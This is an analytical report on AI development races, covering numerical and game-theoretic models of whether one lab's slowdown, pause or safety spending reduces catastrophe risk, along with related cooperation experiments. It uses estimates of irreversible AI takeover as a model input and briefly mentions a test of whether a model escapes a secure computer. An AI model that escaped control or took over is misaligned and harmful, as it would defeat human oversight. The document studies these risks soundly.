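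When progress accelerates, the same lead in months becomes a larger gap in ability. In the 18-month model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a lab takes about 15 months to get halfway and three more to finish. A lab with a three-month lead would finish when its rival was halfway. If it instead paused for those last three months, its rival would catch up. The delay would be the same as from a three-month pause earlier on, but the developer would give up a far larger advantage, and the world would avoid a far larger jump in ability during that time.

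The lead, measured in months, may also grow. A developer that keeps its best model to itself can use it to build the next one, while rivals have to work with weaker models. If the developer sells the model, its rivals' researchers can use it too.

How far this could go depends on a feedback loop that Davidson (2026) describes in *Updates from METR report*. Better models supply more research labour, which adds to the total research effort, and that effort produces better models. Davidson was surprised by how much labour recent models supply, but he thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow the loop, which would give rivals more time to catch up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, extending the trend would bring superintelligence within a year. If that happened, even a lead of two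 or three months could become decisive.

The method of slowing down matters more as AI takes over research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, compares limits on research computing power with a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old for AI research. The limits slow progress more at first, but the age rule slows it more once AI does most of the work. elifland and romeo slightly prefer the limits but would ideally use both. A single developer could adopt either policy, but using only old models would mean giving up the help of newer ones, which might otherwise lengthen its lead.

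### Has one developer sped up the others?

If a developer's work accelerates its rivals, its restraint gains more time than the length of its lead over them. Amodei and Mowshowitz both believe that Anthropic has accelerated its rivals, but neither estimates by how much.

In the best-known example, Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) that Anthropic could have released a chatbot before OpenAI's ChatGPT but didn't want to "kick off a race". OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the race began anyway. This fits the simple accounting, in which withholding a product delays its arrival only until a rival launches something similar. But we can't tell from this example how much ChatGPT sped up other companies, since they might have launched chatbots soon afterwards without it. The account is also Amodei's own, and it reflects well on his company.

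Recent efforts to stop distillation may provide better evidence. If Chinese developers fall further behind after American companies make their models harder to copy, the change in the gap would indicate how much copying had helped. Ahmed's figure of up to nine months is about two months more than Epoch AI's earlier average. But Ahmed also blames export controls and problems with chips, and a possible maximum isn't comparable with an average. Even a result without these problems would apply to companies that copy heavily, and might be little help in predicting how OpenAI would respond if Anthropic stopped.

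To measure how rivals respond to a competitor's launch or pause, researchers would need to know what the rivals had planned to spend and release, and what they did afterwards. Only the companies have those plans, so it is hard to tell whether a pause by a leading American lab would slow its closest rivals or speed them up.

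## How much risk does one lab's slowdown remove in a numerical model?

When one lab slows down, the effect on risk depends on the safety research done in the meantime and on how its rivals respond. The economist Li Gan models both effects in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which follows three equal labs from automated engineering to superhuman science. Gan calculates the risk when all three race, when a common rule slows them all, and when only one slows down.

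### What the labs choose and what they risk

Each lab chooses a research share, the fraction of its computing power used to make models more capable, and keeps it fixed for the whole period. It uses another 5 percent for safety research and the rest to serve customers. When all three labs race, each has a research share of 50 percent and finishes in 18 months.

The danger has two sources. One is the state hazard described earlier, which builds up for as long as a capable system exists. Training a more capable system is also dangerous, because nobody knows yet how it will behave. That part depends on how much capability the lab adds, and going slowly doesn't reduce it by itself. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both parts. At any moment the hazard is

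(h + k × speed) × e^(−S),

where h is the monthly hazard of having a system as capable as the lab's current one, k is the hazard per unit of added capability, speed is the capability gained per month, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Both h and k rise with capability. A year of safety research at the usual rate multiplies all later hazard by about 0.36.

In a race, three quarters of the danger comes from the upper half of the capability scale, which the labs cross in the last three months. A slower lab reaches that half with more safety knowledge, but it also spends longer with each dangerous system.

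A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Let H(x) be the cumulative hazard if every lab has research share x. If the labs choose different shares, the total is

[H(x₁) + H(x₂) + H(x₃)] / 3.

Each lab therefore contributes a third of the hazard when all three go at the same speed.

If the world survives, every lab is worth an amount B, and one of them also wins a prize Π for commercial leadership. Arriving early helps to win it but guarantees nothing, since customers can switch to a later model. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ is 0.075. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of the prize, compared with a third if all three finish together. Each lab tries to maximise

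e^(−total hazard) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B),

which is the chance of survival, times a discount for finishing late, times what the lab expects to be worth. Here T is the month in which the lab finishes, p is its chance of winning the prize, and r is a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month.

### When a lab accepts another month of delay

Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the cumulative hazard that one more month of delay would remove. A value of 1 percent means that H(x) falls by 0.01.

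Under a common rule, all the labs wait together, so no lab's chance of winning the prize changes. A month's delay saves V and loses r, so the labs should accept the delay if V ≥ r.

A lab that waits alone faces a different calculation. With N labs starting level:

1. The lab's own H(x) falls by V, but this is only one Nth of the total, so the total hazard falls by V/N.
2. Finishing a month later costs the lab r, as before.
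3. Its chance of the prize falls by κp(1 − p), which is κ(N − 1)/N² when every lab has a 1/N chance.
4. As a fraction of what the lab expects to be worth, Π/N + B, this loss comes to κ(N − 1)π/N. Here π stands for Π/(Π + NB), the prize's share of the combined value of all the labs.
5. The lab accepts the month if V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N.

Multiplying both sides by N gives

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan sets N, the number of labs, at 3 and π at one half. A racing lab will then delay for a month only if the delay raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 8.3 percent in relative terms, whereas under a common rule a gain of 0.25 percent is enough. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 points of the 8.3, ignoring the two thirds of the benefit that go to the other labs accounts for 0.5, and the discount rate accounts for 0.25. Each racing lab would therefore refuse a month's delay even if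 the same delay by all three would cut the risk from 75 to 73 percent, because that raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by only 8 percent.

In the main version of the model, V shrinks as labs slow down, because a slower lab has less hazard left to remove. Labs under a common rule keep slowing until V falls to 0.25 percent, while racing labs stop at 8.3 percent. Gan chose κ so that racing labs would settle on a 50 percent research share, which makes the speed of the race an input to the model. The outputs are how much slower labs would go under a common rule and what one lab can achieve alone.

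### One lab against a common rule

Under the common rule that is best for the labs in Gan's model, each lab spends only 0.06 percent of its computing power on capability research. The labs take 69 months instead of 18, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 6 percent. If one lab adopts the same research share alone, its rivals cut their shares from 50 to 35 percent and the risk falls to 57 percent. This reduction is 27 percent as large as the one under the common rule. Gan also tests milder restraint.

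| Slow lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab slows | Risk if all three do | One lab's part of the common rule's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The rivals slow down because the restrained lab has almost dropped out of the contest, finishing about four years after them, with its chance of the prize down from a third to about 1 percent. The two rivals now compete only with each other, so each gains slightly less from hurrying, and the saving each requires from a month of delay falls from 8.3 to about 7.5 percent. Their response depends on the size of the prize. When one lab slows only a little, its rivals slow down if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2) and speed up if it is smaller. In Gan's main case both equal 3, so a small slowdown by one lab has no immediate effect on the others.

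By Gan's payoff formula, each lab can expect about 0.48B in the race. If one lab slows to 0.06 percent alone, its expected payoff falls to about 0.38B, while each rival's rises to about 1.0B because the rival is more likely both to survive and to win the prize. Under the common rule each lab would get about 1.6B, so all three would prefer it to the race. But Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to follow the rule would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again.

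The 69-month pace also assumes that nobody outside the rule can catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. If the common rule can delay the labs by at most 12 months, the best research share is 7.7 percent and the risk is 47 percent. If one lab adopted this share and its rivals carried on as before, the risk would fall to about 68 percent.

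### Where the 18 points come from

The formula for total hazard shows how much of the fall from 75 to 57 percent depends on the rivals' response. A risk of 75 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and the common rule's risk of about 6 percent corresponds to 0.060. If one lab slows to 0.06 percent and the others keep their research shares at 50 percent, the total is

(0.060 + 1.386 + 1.386) / 3 = 0.944,

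which gives a risk of about 61 percent. So 14 of the 18 percentage points come from the assumption that a third of the hazard belongs to the restrained lab and nobody replaces it. The rivals' slowdown adds only four or five points.

If only one of the three labs slows down, it achieves less than a third of the common rule's reduction in risk because each further slowdown removes more risk than the one before, as with the independent risks described earlier. If the labs slowed one after another without otherwise responding, the first would lower the risk by 14 points, the second by 22 and the third by 34.

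The result changes a lot if someone replaces what the slow lab gives up. The next table applies the formula to several possibilities. Only the 57 percent in its first row is Gan's figure.

| What happens when one lab slows to 0.06% | Other labs' research share | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Its two rivals slow down as Gan calculates | 35% | 57% |
| Its rivals carry on as before | 50% | 61% |
| Its rivals get the research chips it no longer needs | 50%, plus half as many research chips again | 66% |
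| Its rivals take over half of its hazard | 50% | 69% |
| Its rivals take over nine tenths of its hazard | 50% | 74% |
| Its rivals take over all of its hazard | 50% | 75% |
| An equally fast and dangerous newcomer joins them | 50% | Just over 75% |

Rivals getting the slowed lab's chips adds less risk than rivals taking over its hazard, because research speed rises only with the square root of computing power. Rivals might take over the hazard if the danger depends on how widely people use AI and the slowed lab's customers switch to them. A new lab could also realistically join the race when developers outside the leading group are only a few months behind. That would recreate the original three-lab race, so the other labs would have no reason to slow down either.

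Gan's results for a race between two labs suggest that the risk might fall if a third lab dropped out and the other two took over its hazard. In a two-lab race, each lab carries half of the hazard, so it bears more of the danger it creates, and it has only one competitor for the prize. Each cuts its research share to 11 percent, and the risk is 53 percent. But the two companies would have to recognise that they now carried more of the danger and cut their research by more than three quarters. If they did not change their research, the risk would still be 75 percent.

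The formula also treats each lab's danger as separate. In Gan's main result, the two rivals finish after about 20 months, yet the slow lab's hazard continues for another four years, unaffected by the rivals' much more capable systems. If only the first lab to finish mattered and all the labs were equally careful, one lab's slowdown would reduce the risk only by leading the others to slow down. The 57 percent figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of what one lab could achieve if every lab can cause a catastrophe independently and rivals don't replace the slow lab's work, but it is too optimistic if they replace much of it.

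### Where the numbers come from

The 75 percent risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which gave its figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how fast AI would advance and how hard alignment would be. In the example, the AI Futures Project assumes three frontier companies and an 18-month full-speed period with a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. It also assumes that outside assessors could limit each company's risk, and that this would reduce the total to about 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China.

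Gan uses the 40 percent figure to estimate how productive safety research is. The model treats the assessors' regime as an initial 12-month pause in which computing power stops growing and safety research continues at its usual rate. The AI Futures Project, however, was describing a system that would reward safer methods as well as slower progress. Nobody has measured what a month of safety research achieves, so the estimate depends on one group's judgment and Gan's interpretation of it.

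The 50 percent research share may be too low. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. The corresponding figure in the model is 55 percent. If racing labs have a research share of 75 percent, the risk in the race rises to 79 percent. One lab's slowdown to the common-rule pace would still remove about 14 percentage points if its rivals didn't respond, so the research share matters much less than the assumption about replacement.

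Gan repeats the main calculation with a 25 percent risk at full speed, the figure that the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 for AI takeover by 2100. The common rule then reduces the risk to 3.8 percent. A racing lab requires an extra month to reduce the risk by 1.7 percent, which is about seven times what the common rule requires, compared with 33 times in the main calculation. Gan doesn't report the effect of one lab's restraint in this case, but the formula gives a risk of about 18.5 percent if the rivals carry on. One lab therefore achieves 31 percent of the common rule's reduction, compared with 20 percent on the same assumption when the full-speed risk is 75 percent. When the full-speed risk is lower, one lab removes fewer percentage points, but its share of the common rule's reduction is closer to a third.

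The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of only 5 to 10 percent. Below about 12 percent, the model can no longer explain a 50 percent research share as the result of a contest, because labs that discount the future and neglect other labs' losses would go faster than that even without a contest. The model also fails to reproduce that share if the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months. In these cases, the hazard can still be divided among labs, but Gan's prediction of how rivals respond does not apply.

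### When delay adds risk

For racing labs in the main case, a month of delay lowers risk by 10.8 percent through added safety knowledge and raises it by 2.6 percent through longer exposure to dangerous systems. The net reduction is the 8.3 percent above, allowing for rounding. If the same total danger were spread over nine months instead of 18, longer exposure would raise risk by 6.4 percent, and added safety knowledge would lower it by 11 percent, only slightly more than in the main case. If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down would add risk at every research share.

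The date of a pause matters too. Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a single lab that can choose when to stop and resume. It includes no competing labs, only a limit of 12 months on how late the lab may reach any level of capability. For a lab that afterwards continues along the path it would have followed anyway,

value of a month = knowledge gained in a month × hazard still ahead − hazard of waiting.

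At the start of the full-speed path, this value is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. It falls as the lab advances because the lab's current system becomes more dangerous and less future hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. After about month 16 of 18, a pause with safety research at its usual rate increases the risk.

A pause reduces risk more if the lab moves its research chips to safety work. Pausing this way for the first twelve months would reduce the single lab's risk from 75 to 15 percent. If one of three racing labs paused this way while the others carried on, the total risk would be about 62 percent under the formula for total hazard. The one-year pause would therefore reduce risk almost as much as if that lab alone adopted the 69-month pace, and the lab would finish only a year behind its rivals.

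Pausing could even be in the lab's own interest. The payoff formula gives the pausing lab about 0.53B, compared with 0.48B in the race, because its better chance of survival outweighs its smaller chance of winning the prize. Labs in Gan's race cannot choose such a pause, because they must keep their research shares constant and spend 5 percent on safety throughout. Gan lists this restriction among the model's limits, and also notes that labs earn nothing from customers before they finish. Lost sales could easily cancel the small gain from pausing, but the result weakens the claim that a lab must lose by holding back alone.

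The benefit of an early pause depends on how much of what researchers learn stays useful for later systems. If half of that knowledge stops being useful and safety research becomes three times as productive with more capable models, the best time to start a year-long pause moves to about month nine. Waiting until then leaves the single lab with a risk of 27 percent, compared with 30 percent if it pauses at once. Amodei makes this kind of argument when he says that current models give researchers much more to study than those of 2023 did.

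A pause can reduce the risk even if the lab learns nothing, because the lab gains chips while it waits and then moves through the most dangerous levels faster. In the companion paper, a 12-month pause at the start cuts the risk by 4.7 points for this reason alone, but a pause that starts after about month 13 raises it. These results assume that making an advance faster does not make it more dangerous. The AI Futures Project, however, warns that stored-up computing power could lead to a very fast takeoff once an international slowdown ended.

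### Publishing everything

The race would also slow down if every lab published all its capability findings immediately. Each lab's research would then advance every lab's systems equally, so no lab could gain a head start or improve its chance of winning the prize by working faster. A lab deciding whether to speed up would weigh the extra hazard against the earlier finish as a common rule does, because both would result from the same shared progress. Its condition for accepting a month of delay would become V ≥ r, so the labs would slow to the coordinated pace while still choosing their own research shares.

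Removing the contest alone would achieve most of this when the full-speed risk is 75 percent. If the labs kept separate frontiers but a lottery decided which lab got the prize, they would take 55 months and the risk would be 12 percent. If they still competed for the prize but each took full account of the hazard from its own research, the risk would be 33 percent. Competition is so damaging in the main case because each lab also neglects the other labs' losses. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard gives its gains from speed three times as much weight relative to the hazard.

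One lab cannot bring this about if it is the only one to publish, since it would give its rivals an advantage and get nothing in return. Gan also notes that publication would be delayed in practice, that labs would keep some research private, and that foreign competitors could read the results. The AI Futures Project likes the idea of making all AI research public under an international agreement, but finds it less desirable for the United States to do this alone. For domestic rules it recommends publishing only safety research, partly because a company that secretly used those chips to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the benefit with all its competitors.

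## When do rivals slow down in response?

When a developer holds back, rivals might speed up because they have a better chance of taking the lead, carry on as before, or slow down because they no longer need to hurry. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, rivals cut their research shares from 50 to 35 percent when one lab almost drops out. Results differ in other models, depending on what rivals can see, what the loser of the race gets and whether waiting makes anyone safer.

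### An early model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

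A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e measures enmity between the teams. When e = 1, a team thinks losing the race is as bad as a disaster.

The table gives the probability of disaster when e = 1 and µ = 2, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What each team knows | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 33% | 60% |
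| Only its own capability | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 53% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. The exception requires both that each team knows only its own capability and that skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

More surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. If every capability is public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ:

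1. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ.
2. Overtaking is therefore worth at most s − Δ to the second team, while losing is worth (1 − e)s.
3. Overtaking isn't worthwhile if s is Δ/e or less.
4. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if its lead is larger than e.

Suppose e = 1 and three teams have capabilities of 1.5, 0.9 and 0.8. The leader is 0.6 ahead, so the risk of disaster is 40 percent. If the second team drops out, the lead grows to 0.7 and the risk falls to 30 percent. If the third team drops out, the risk stays at 40 percent. But if the leader drops out, the remaining teams are only 0.1 apart, and the risk rises to 90 percent. Going from three teams to two lowers the risk on average, but the effect of losing a particular team depends on how close together the others are.

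These teams choose their safety levels only once, so they can't respond if a rival pauses. The model can be used to compare different races, but it doesn't show how rivals react during one.

### Two firms and a rising safety line

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Full speed is 1 and a pause is 0. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Neither firm is in danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

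At full speed, a firm's own development makes its profits grow at rate α, while its rival's makes them shrink at a smaller rate β. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves by moving along the safety line at speed g. If the hazard is the same, λ, everywhere above the line, the outcome depends on two cutoffs:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain joint pacing, and racing for ever is an equilibrium.
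- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing for ever is not.

Suppose that α is 20 percent a year, β is 10 percent, and safety advances at half of full speed. Racing together then adds 5 percentage points a year to each firm's profit growth, so pacing can't last if the hazard is below 5 percent a year. A leader that slows down alone gives up 10 points of growth, so if the hazard is above 10 percent, a leader on the safety line gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. If safety advanced at 80 percent of full speed, the cutoffs would fall to 2 and 4 percent, because the firms would give up less by staying on the safety line.

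Between the cutoffs, a developer gains from slowing down only if its rival eventually slows too. Fudenberg and Koh give an example of a leader that slows to the pace of safety until its rival catches up. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader's payoff is 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 it would get by racing from the start. If both firms then keep to the pace of safety, the leader's payoff is about 0.370 under their formulas.

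In both cases, the rival races until it catches up. A rival that keeps going at full speed in the first months of a leader's pause may therefore still slow down later. Fudenberg and Koh find that the rival has a reason to hurry, because the leader is less willing to wait for a slow rival.

Pacing can fail if the leader's systems are already far beyond what it can handle safely. The leader would have to pause for a long time, losing growth while its existing systems remained dangerous, so it prefers to race. Restraint is therefore more likely to spread if it begins before developers reach that point.

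The firms in this model care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if the firms also cared about harm to everyone else.

### When rivals can hide their progress

Each firm can help sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if the other starts racing, but it has to notice the breach first. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay of L between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the model. A firm that secretly races gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival finds out.

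When the hazard is between the cutoffs, pacing is possible only if this delay is short enough. With the growth rates above, a hazard of 6 percent a year and a discount rate of 15 percent, the longest delay that still allows pacing is about two years. If profits, hazard and discounting all moved ten times as fast, the limit would be about two and a half months. Developers that keep their best models in-house for months could easily exceed that. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could let an outside evaluator such as METR track their internal progress.

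Armstrong and colleagues found instead that information makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model use it to decide how many precautions to drop in a single contest. Fudenberg and Koh's firms use it to detect cheating and respond. Information is more likely to help if developers have something to enforce.

### Does a shared catastrophe cancel out?

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) argues that a bigger catastrophe wouldn't make rivals more careful, because it would hurt the loser of the race as much as the winner. Tan models two states competing for AGI, but intends the argument to cover any race with a shared catastrophe and a large prize for the winner.

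Let V be the value of AGI, I the cost of deploying it, D the damage from a catastrophe and π the probability that the AGI is safe. If the follower gets a share S of the value, the payoffs are:

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player wants to deploy first as soon as leading is better than following. The term (1 − π)D appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out of the comparison. The player therefore deploys once V reaches

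I / [(1 − 2S)π],

which doesn't depend on D at all. But deployment is worth more than nothing to the leader only if V is above

[I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π].

Tan calls the gap between these two values the "suicide region". A player in this region deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so, because it thinks following would be worse. The gap widens as D grows.

The cancellation depends on π being the same in both payoffs. In other words, if one player holds back, the other must deploy an equally dangerous system at the same moment. Suppose instead that the rival needs more time, and that safety research in the meantime raises the probability of safe AGI from π to π′. If the follower gets none of the value, the advantage of deploying first is

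πV − I − (π′ − π)D.

The damage from a catastrophe is now a reason to wait. Tan's formula for how safety improves over time implies that if π took three years to reach 50 percent, another month would raise it by about one percentage point. The table shows the effect of that increase when I = 1.

| Damage from a catastrophe (D) | Deploys at V = … if waiting adds no safety | Deploys at V = … if waiting adds one point | Breaks even at V = … |
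|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 4 | 102 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 22 | 1,002 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 202 | 10,002 |

The cancellation therefore no longer holds if delay lowers the risk. Most of the suicide region remains, however, because the developer still deploys long before it would break even. The region would disappear only if waiting removed the danger entirely.

Tan also considers a player who believes its rival is less careful. In that case π′ is lower than π, and a larger catastrophe becomes a reason to hurry. A developer deciding whether to wait must therefore compare the safety gained during the delay with the safety lost if a less careful rival wins. A developer with no lead gains almost nothing from the delay, so Tan's result comes closest to holding when the leaders are tied.

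In Tan's model, players have less reason to rush if the loser gets part of the prize. In the example, giving the loser a quarter of the prize would raise the value at which players deploy from 2 to 4, and an equal split would remove any reason to go first. The model assumes that the winner of a race to AGI gets nearly everything, which is less plausible for a race to release a slightly better product.

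Tan expects monitoring to have mixed effects. A leader that can see its rival is far behind can take time to work on safety. But a trailing player that sees its rival is about to win may deploy an unsafe system in desperation.

### Fewer rivals and credible promises

The race model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, described earlier, gives more reason for hope about one firm's influence. UChicago Harris reports that if a company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. Presumably the competitors have less to gain from hurrying when the other company is moving slowly.

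The commitment has to be convincing because a developer could otherwise resume at full speed as soon as its rivals slowed down. A company that pauses for six weeks while keeping its chips and staff shows that it is willing to accept a setback, but it hasn't committed to staying slow.

The number of firms also affects what happens if a restrained developer's chips go to its rivals. In this model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. With only a few firms, more resources can also make AGI safer, since firms can do more safety work while moving faster. Above a critical number of firms, more resources make AGI more dangerous. If only a few rivals remain, they could therefore become both faster and safer after taking over the chips. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that adding a cautious public project could make private firms more careful.

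### Experiments with danger lines

Researchers have tested how people respond to a shared catastrophe by giving groups real money to lose. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a game by the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues in which six players each started with €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept their remaining money. If it didn't, they had a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of losing it all, depending on the group.

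Each player's fair share was €20. If nobody contributed, a player could expect to keep €36 at the lowest risk, €20 at the middle one and €4 at the highest. Contributing was clearly better for everyone only when the risk was 90 percent, and even then only about half of the groups reached the target.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg tested whether it matters that people know where the danger begins. They divided 400 students in Germany into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost money. Before buying, students made non-binding announcements of how much they intended to contribute.

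| What the students knew | Chips needed | Loss for each student | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold only | 150 | €10 to €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Loss only | 100 to 200 | €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not significantly affect cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold sharply reduced it. In 16 of the 20 groups that didn't know the threshold, students bought so few chips that catastrophe was certain. Among students who knew the threshold, 98 percent contributed at least what they had promised, while about four in five of those who didn't know it contributed less than they had promised.

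### Why a known line changes the game

The students' incentives explain the difference. Suppose that the threshold is 150 and the other nine students each buy 15 chips. Buying the last 15 costs the tenth student €5.25 (€6 minus a €0.75 return on those chips) and prevents a loss of €15. Each student therefore wants to contribute as long as the others do. This is a coordination problem, in which people need to trust one another but have no reason to cheat once they do. The group can still fail, because nobody has a reason to contribute if the others won't.

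If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 and the group has already bought more than 100 chips, an extra €1 chip lowers the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point. The buyer gains €0.15 from the lower risk and the usual €0.05, so the buyer loses €0.80 overall. The group as a whole gains €2, so the students are in a prisoner's dilemma.

Kagan's chicken shopper faces the same kind of uncertainty but has a moral reason not to buy, because morality counts everyone's suffering. A player who counts only their own losses finds the chance of preventing harm too small to justify restraint.

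Less uncertainty should do less damage. In this game, contributing would remain worthwhile if the possible thresholds covered a range of less than about 16 chips, instead of 100. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg tested whether cooperation breaks down beyond such a dividing line, and found that behaviour changed sharply around it, as they had predicted.

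Other experiments mostly agree. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups can usually coordinate when they know the threshold and usually fail when they don't, although people still cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports mixed evidence on whether groups do better when they at least know the odds of each possible threshold.

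These results show the importance of Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that both firms always know exactly where the safety line is. AI developers don't know this. Rivals might more readily follow one another's restraint if they agreed on a test that marked the danger clearly, such as whether a model escapes from a secure computer. But the test would have to track the real danger closely, because if developers thought the real line could be far above the agreed one, each would again be tempted to go a little further.

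### From student groups to AI companies

In all the models, rivals are more likely to slow down when they have less to lose by coming second. They also need to believe that a catastrophe would hurt them and that waiting makes it less likely. Leading AI companies meet these conditions only partly. They would suffer in a catastrophe like everyone else, but they compete for a large prize, can hide their best AI systems and disagree about how much danger there is.

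The experiments are better evidence about which conditions help than about how often companies would cooperate. The students played for a few euros, and in Barrett and Dannenberg's game they had only one round of contributions, so nobody could see another player's sacrifice before deciding whether to follow. Companies deal with one another for years and can respond to what their rivals do. They are also fewer and larger. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* points out that a large polluter whose help is needed to avoid a catastrophe has a selfish reason to act once it trusts enough of the others. A leading AI developer could be in the same position.

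A developer that keeps going while its rivals pause can also take their customers and staff, and perhaps a lasting lead. The students didn't face this temptation, since a student who contributed nothing saved a few euros but took nothing from those who contributed. The success rates of 8 and 10 groups out of 10 are therefore probably too optimistic for AI companies, even if the companies all knew where the danger began. An experiment closer to their situation would give an extra prize to whoever contributed least and let the players watch one another before deciding.

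## Does one developer's safety spending help if rivals do not match it?

A developer that doubts its rivals would slow down if it did can keep competing and spend more on safety instead. This may make its own systems less dangerous, whatever its rivals do. Its research may also produce methods that make rivals' systems safer, if the rivals adopt them.

### Safer systems and shared methods

If three equal labs have a total risk of 75 percent, as in Gan's model, each contributes a third of a cumulative hazard of 1.386. Suppose one lab finds a method that halves the hazard of any lab using it. The figures below are only an illustration and assume that no lab changes speed.

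| Who uses the method | Cumulative hazard | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.386 | 75% |
| Only the lab that found it | 1.155 | 68.5% |
| That lab and one rival | 0.924 | 60.3% |
| All three labs | 0.693 | 50% |

If the lab keeps the method to itself, it achieves about a quarter of the possible reduction in risk. If every lab adopts the method, one lab's discovery protects the world, which is the best-shot case described earlier. The lab also has a selfish reason to publish, since a catastrophe at any lab would ruin it too. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 25 to 31.5 percent if it alone uses the method, and to 50 percent if all three labs do. Keeping the method secret makes sense for the lab only if it would lose a large commercial advantage by sharing.

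If only the first powerful system can cause a catastrophe, the safety of a lab's own system matters only if that lab finishes first. Suppose three labs are equally likely to finish first, and each one's system would have a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If one lab cuts its own risk to 50 percent, the overall risk falls to about 67 percent. But if its safety work also reduces its chance of finishing first to 20 percent, the overall risk is 70 percent. If the danger comes entirely from the most reckless lab, a careful lab's spending helps only if the reckless one adopts its methods.

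In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan asks whether the computing power for extra safety research should come from customers or from capability research. The model follows a single regulated lab and limits how much service its customers can lose. Raising the lab's safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent throughout the 18 months, using computing power taken from customers, cuts the risk from 75 to 57.7 percent. Using more of the extra computing power early works better, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger. The best such plan starts with over a third of the lab's computing power in safety and returns to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability. It cuts the risk to 51 percent, almost halving the hazard.

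Both plans keep capability research at its usual pace, and customers lose services worth about two months of normal use. If one of three racing labs followed either plan and the other two did not, the total risk would be about 70 percent with steady spending and 69 percent with early spending. These estimates don't include the possibility that customers would switch to a rival with more computing power to offer.

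### Why safer labs may race faster

Safety research can also make speed more attractive. Once a lab knows how to make its systems safer, another month of delay removes less danger, so the lab may decide to hurry. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan tests this by raising every lab's safety share, and separately by making everyone's safety research more productive, and then lets the labs choose new research shares. The risks in the next table are Gan's own results, except those at an unchanged pace for the two higher safety shares, which come from applying Gan's formulas.

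| Change at all three labs | New research share | Risk if research stayed at 50% | Risk after labs speed up | Part of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
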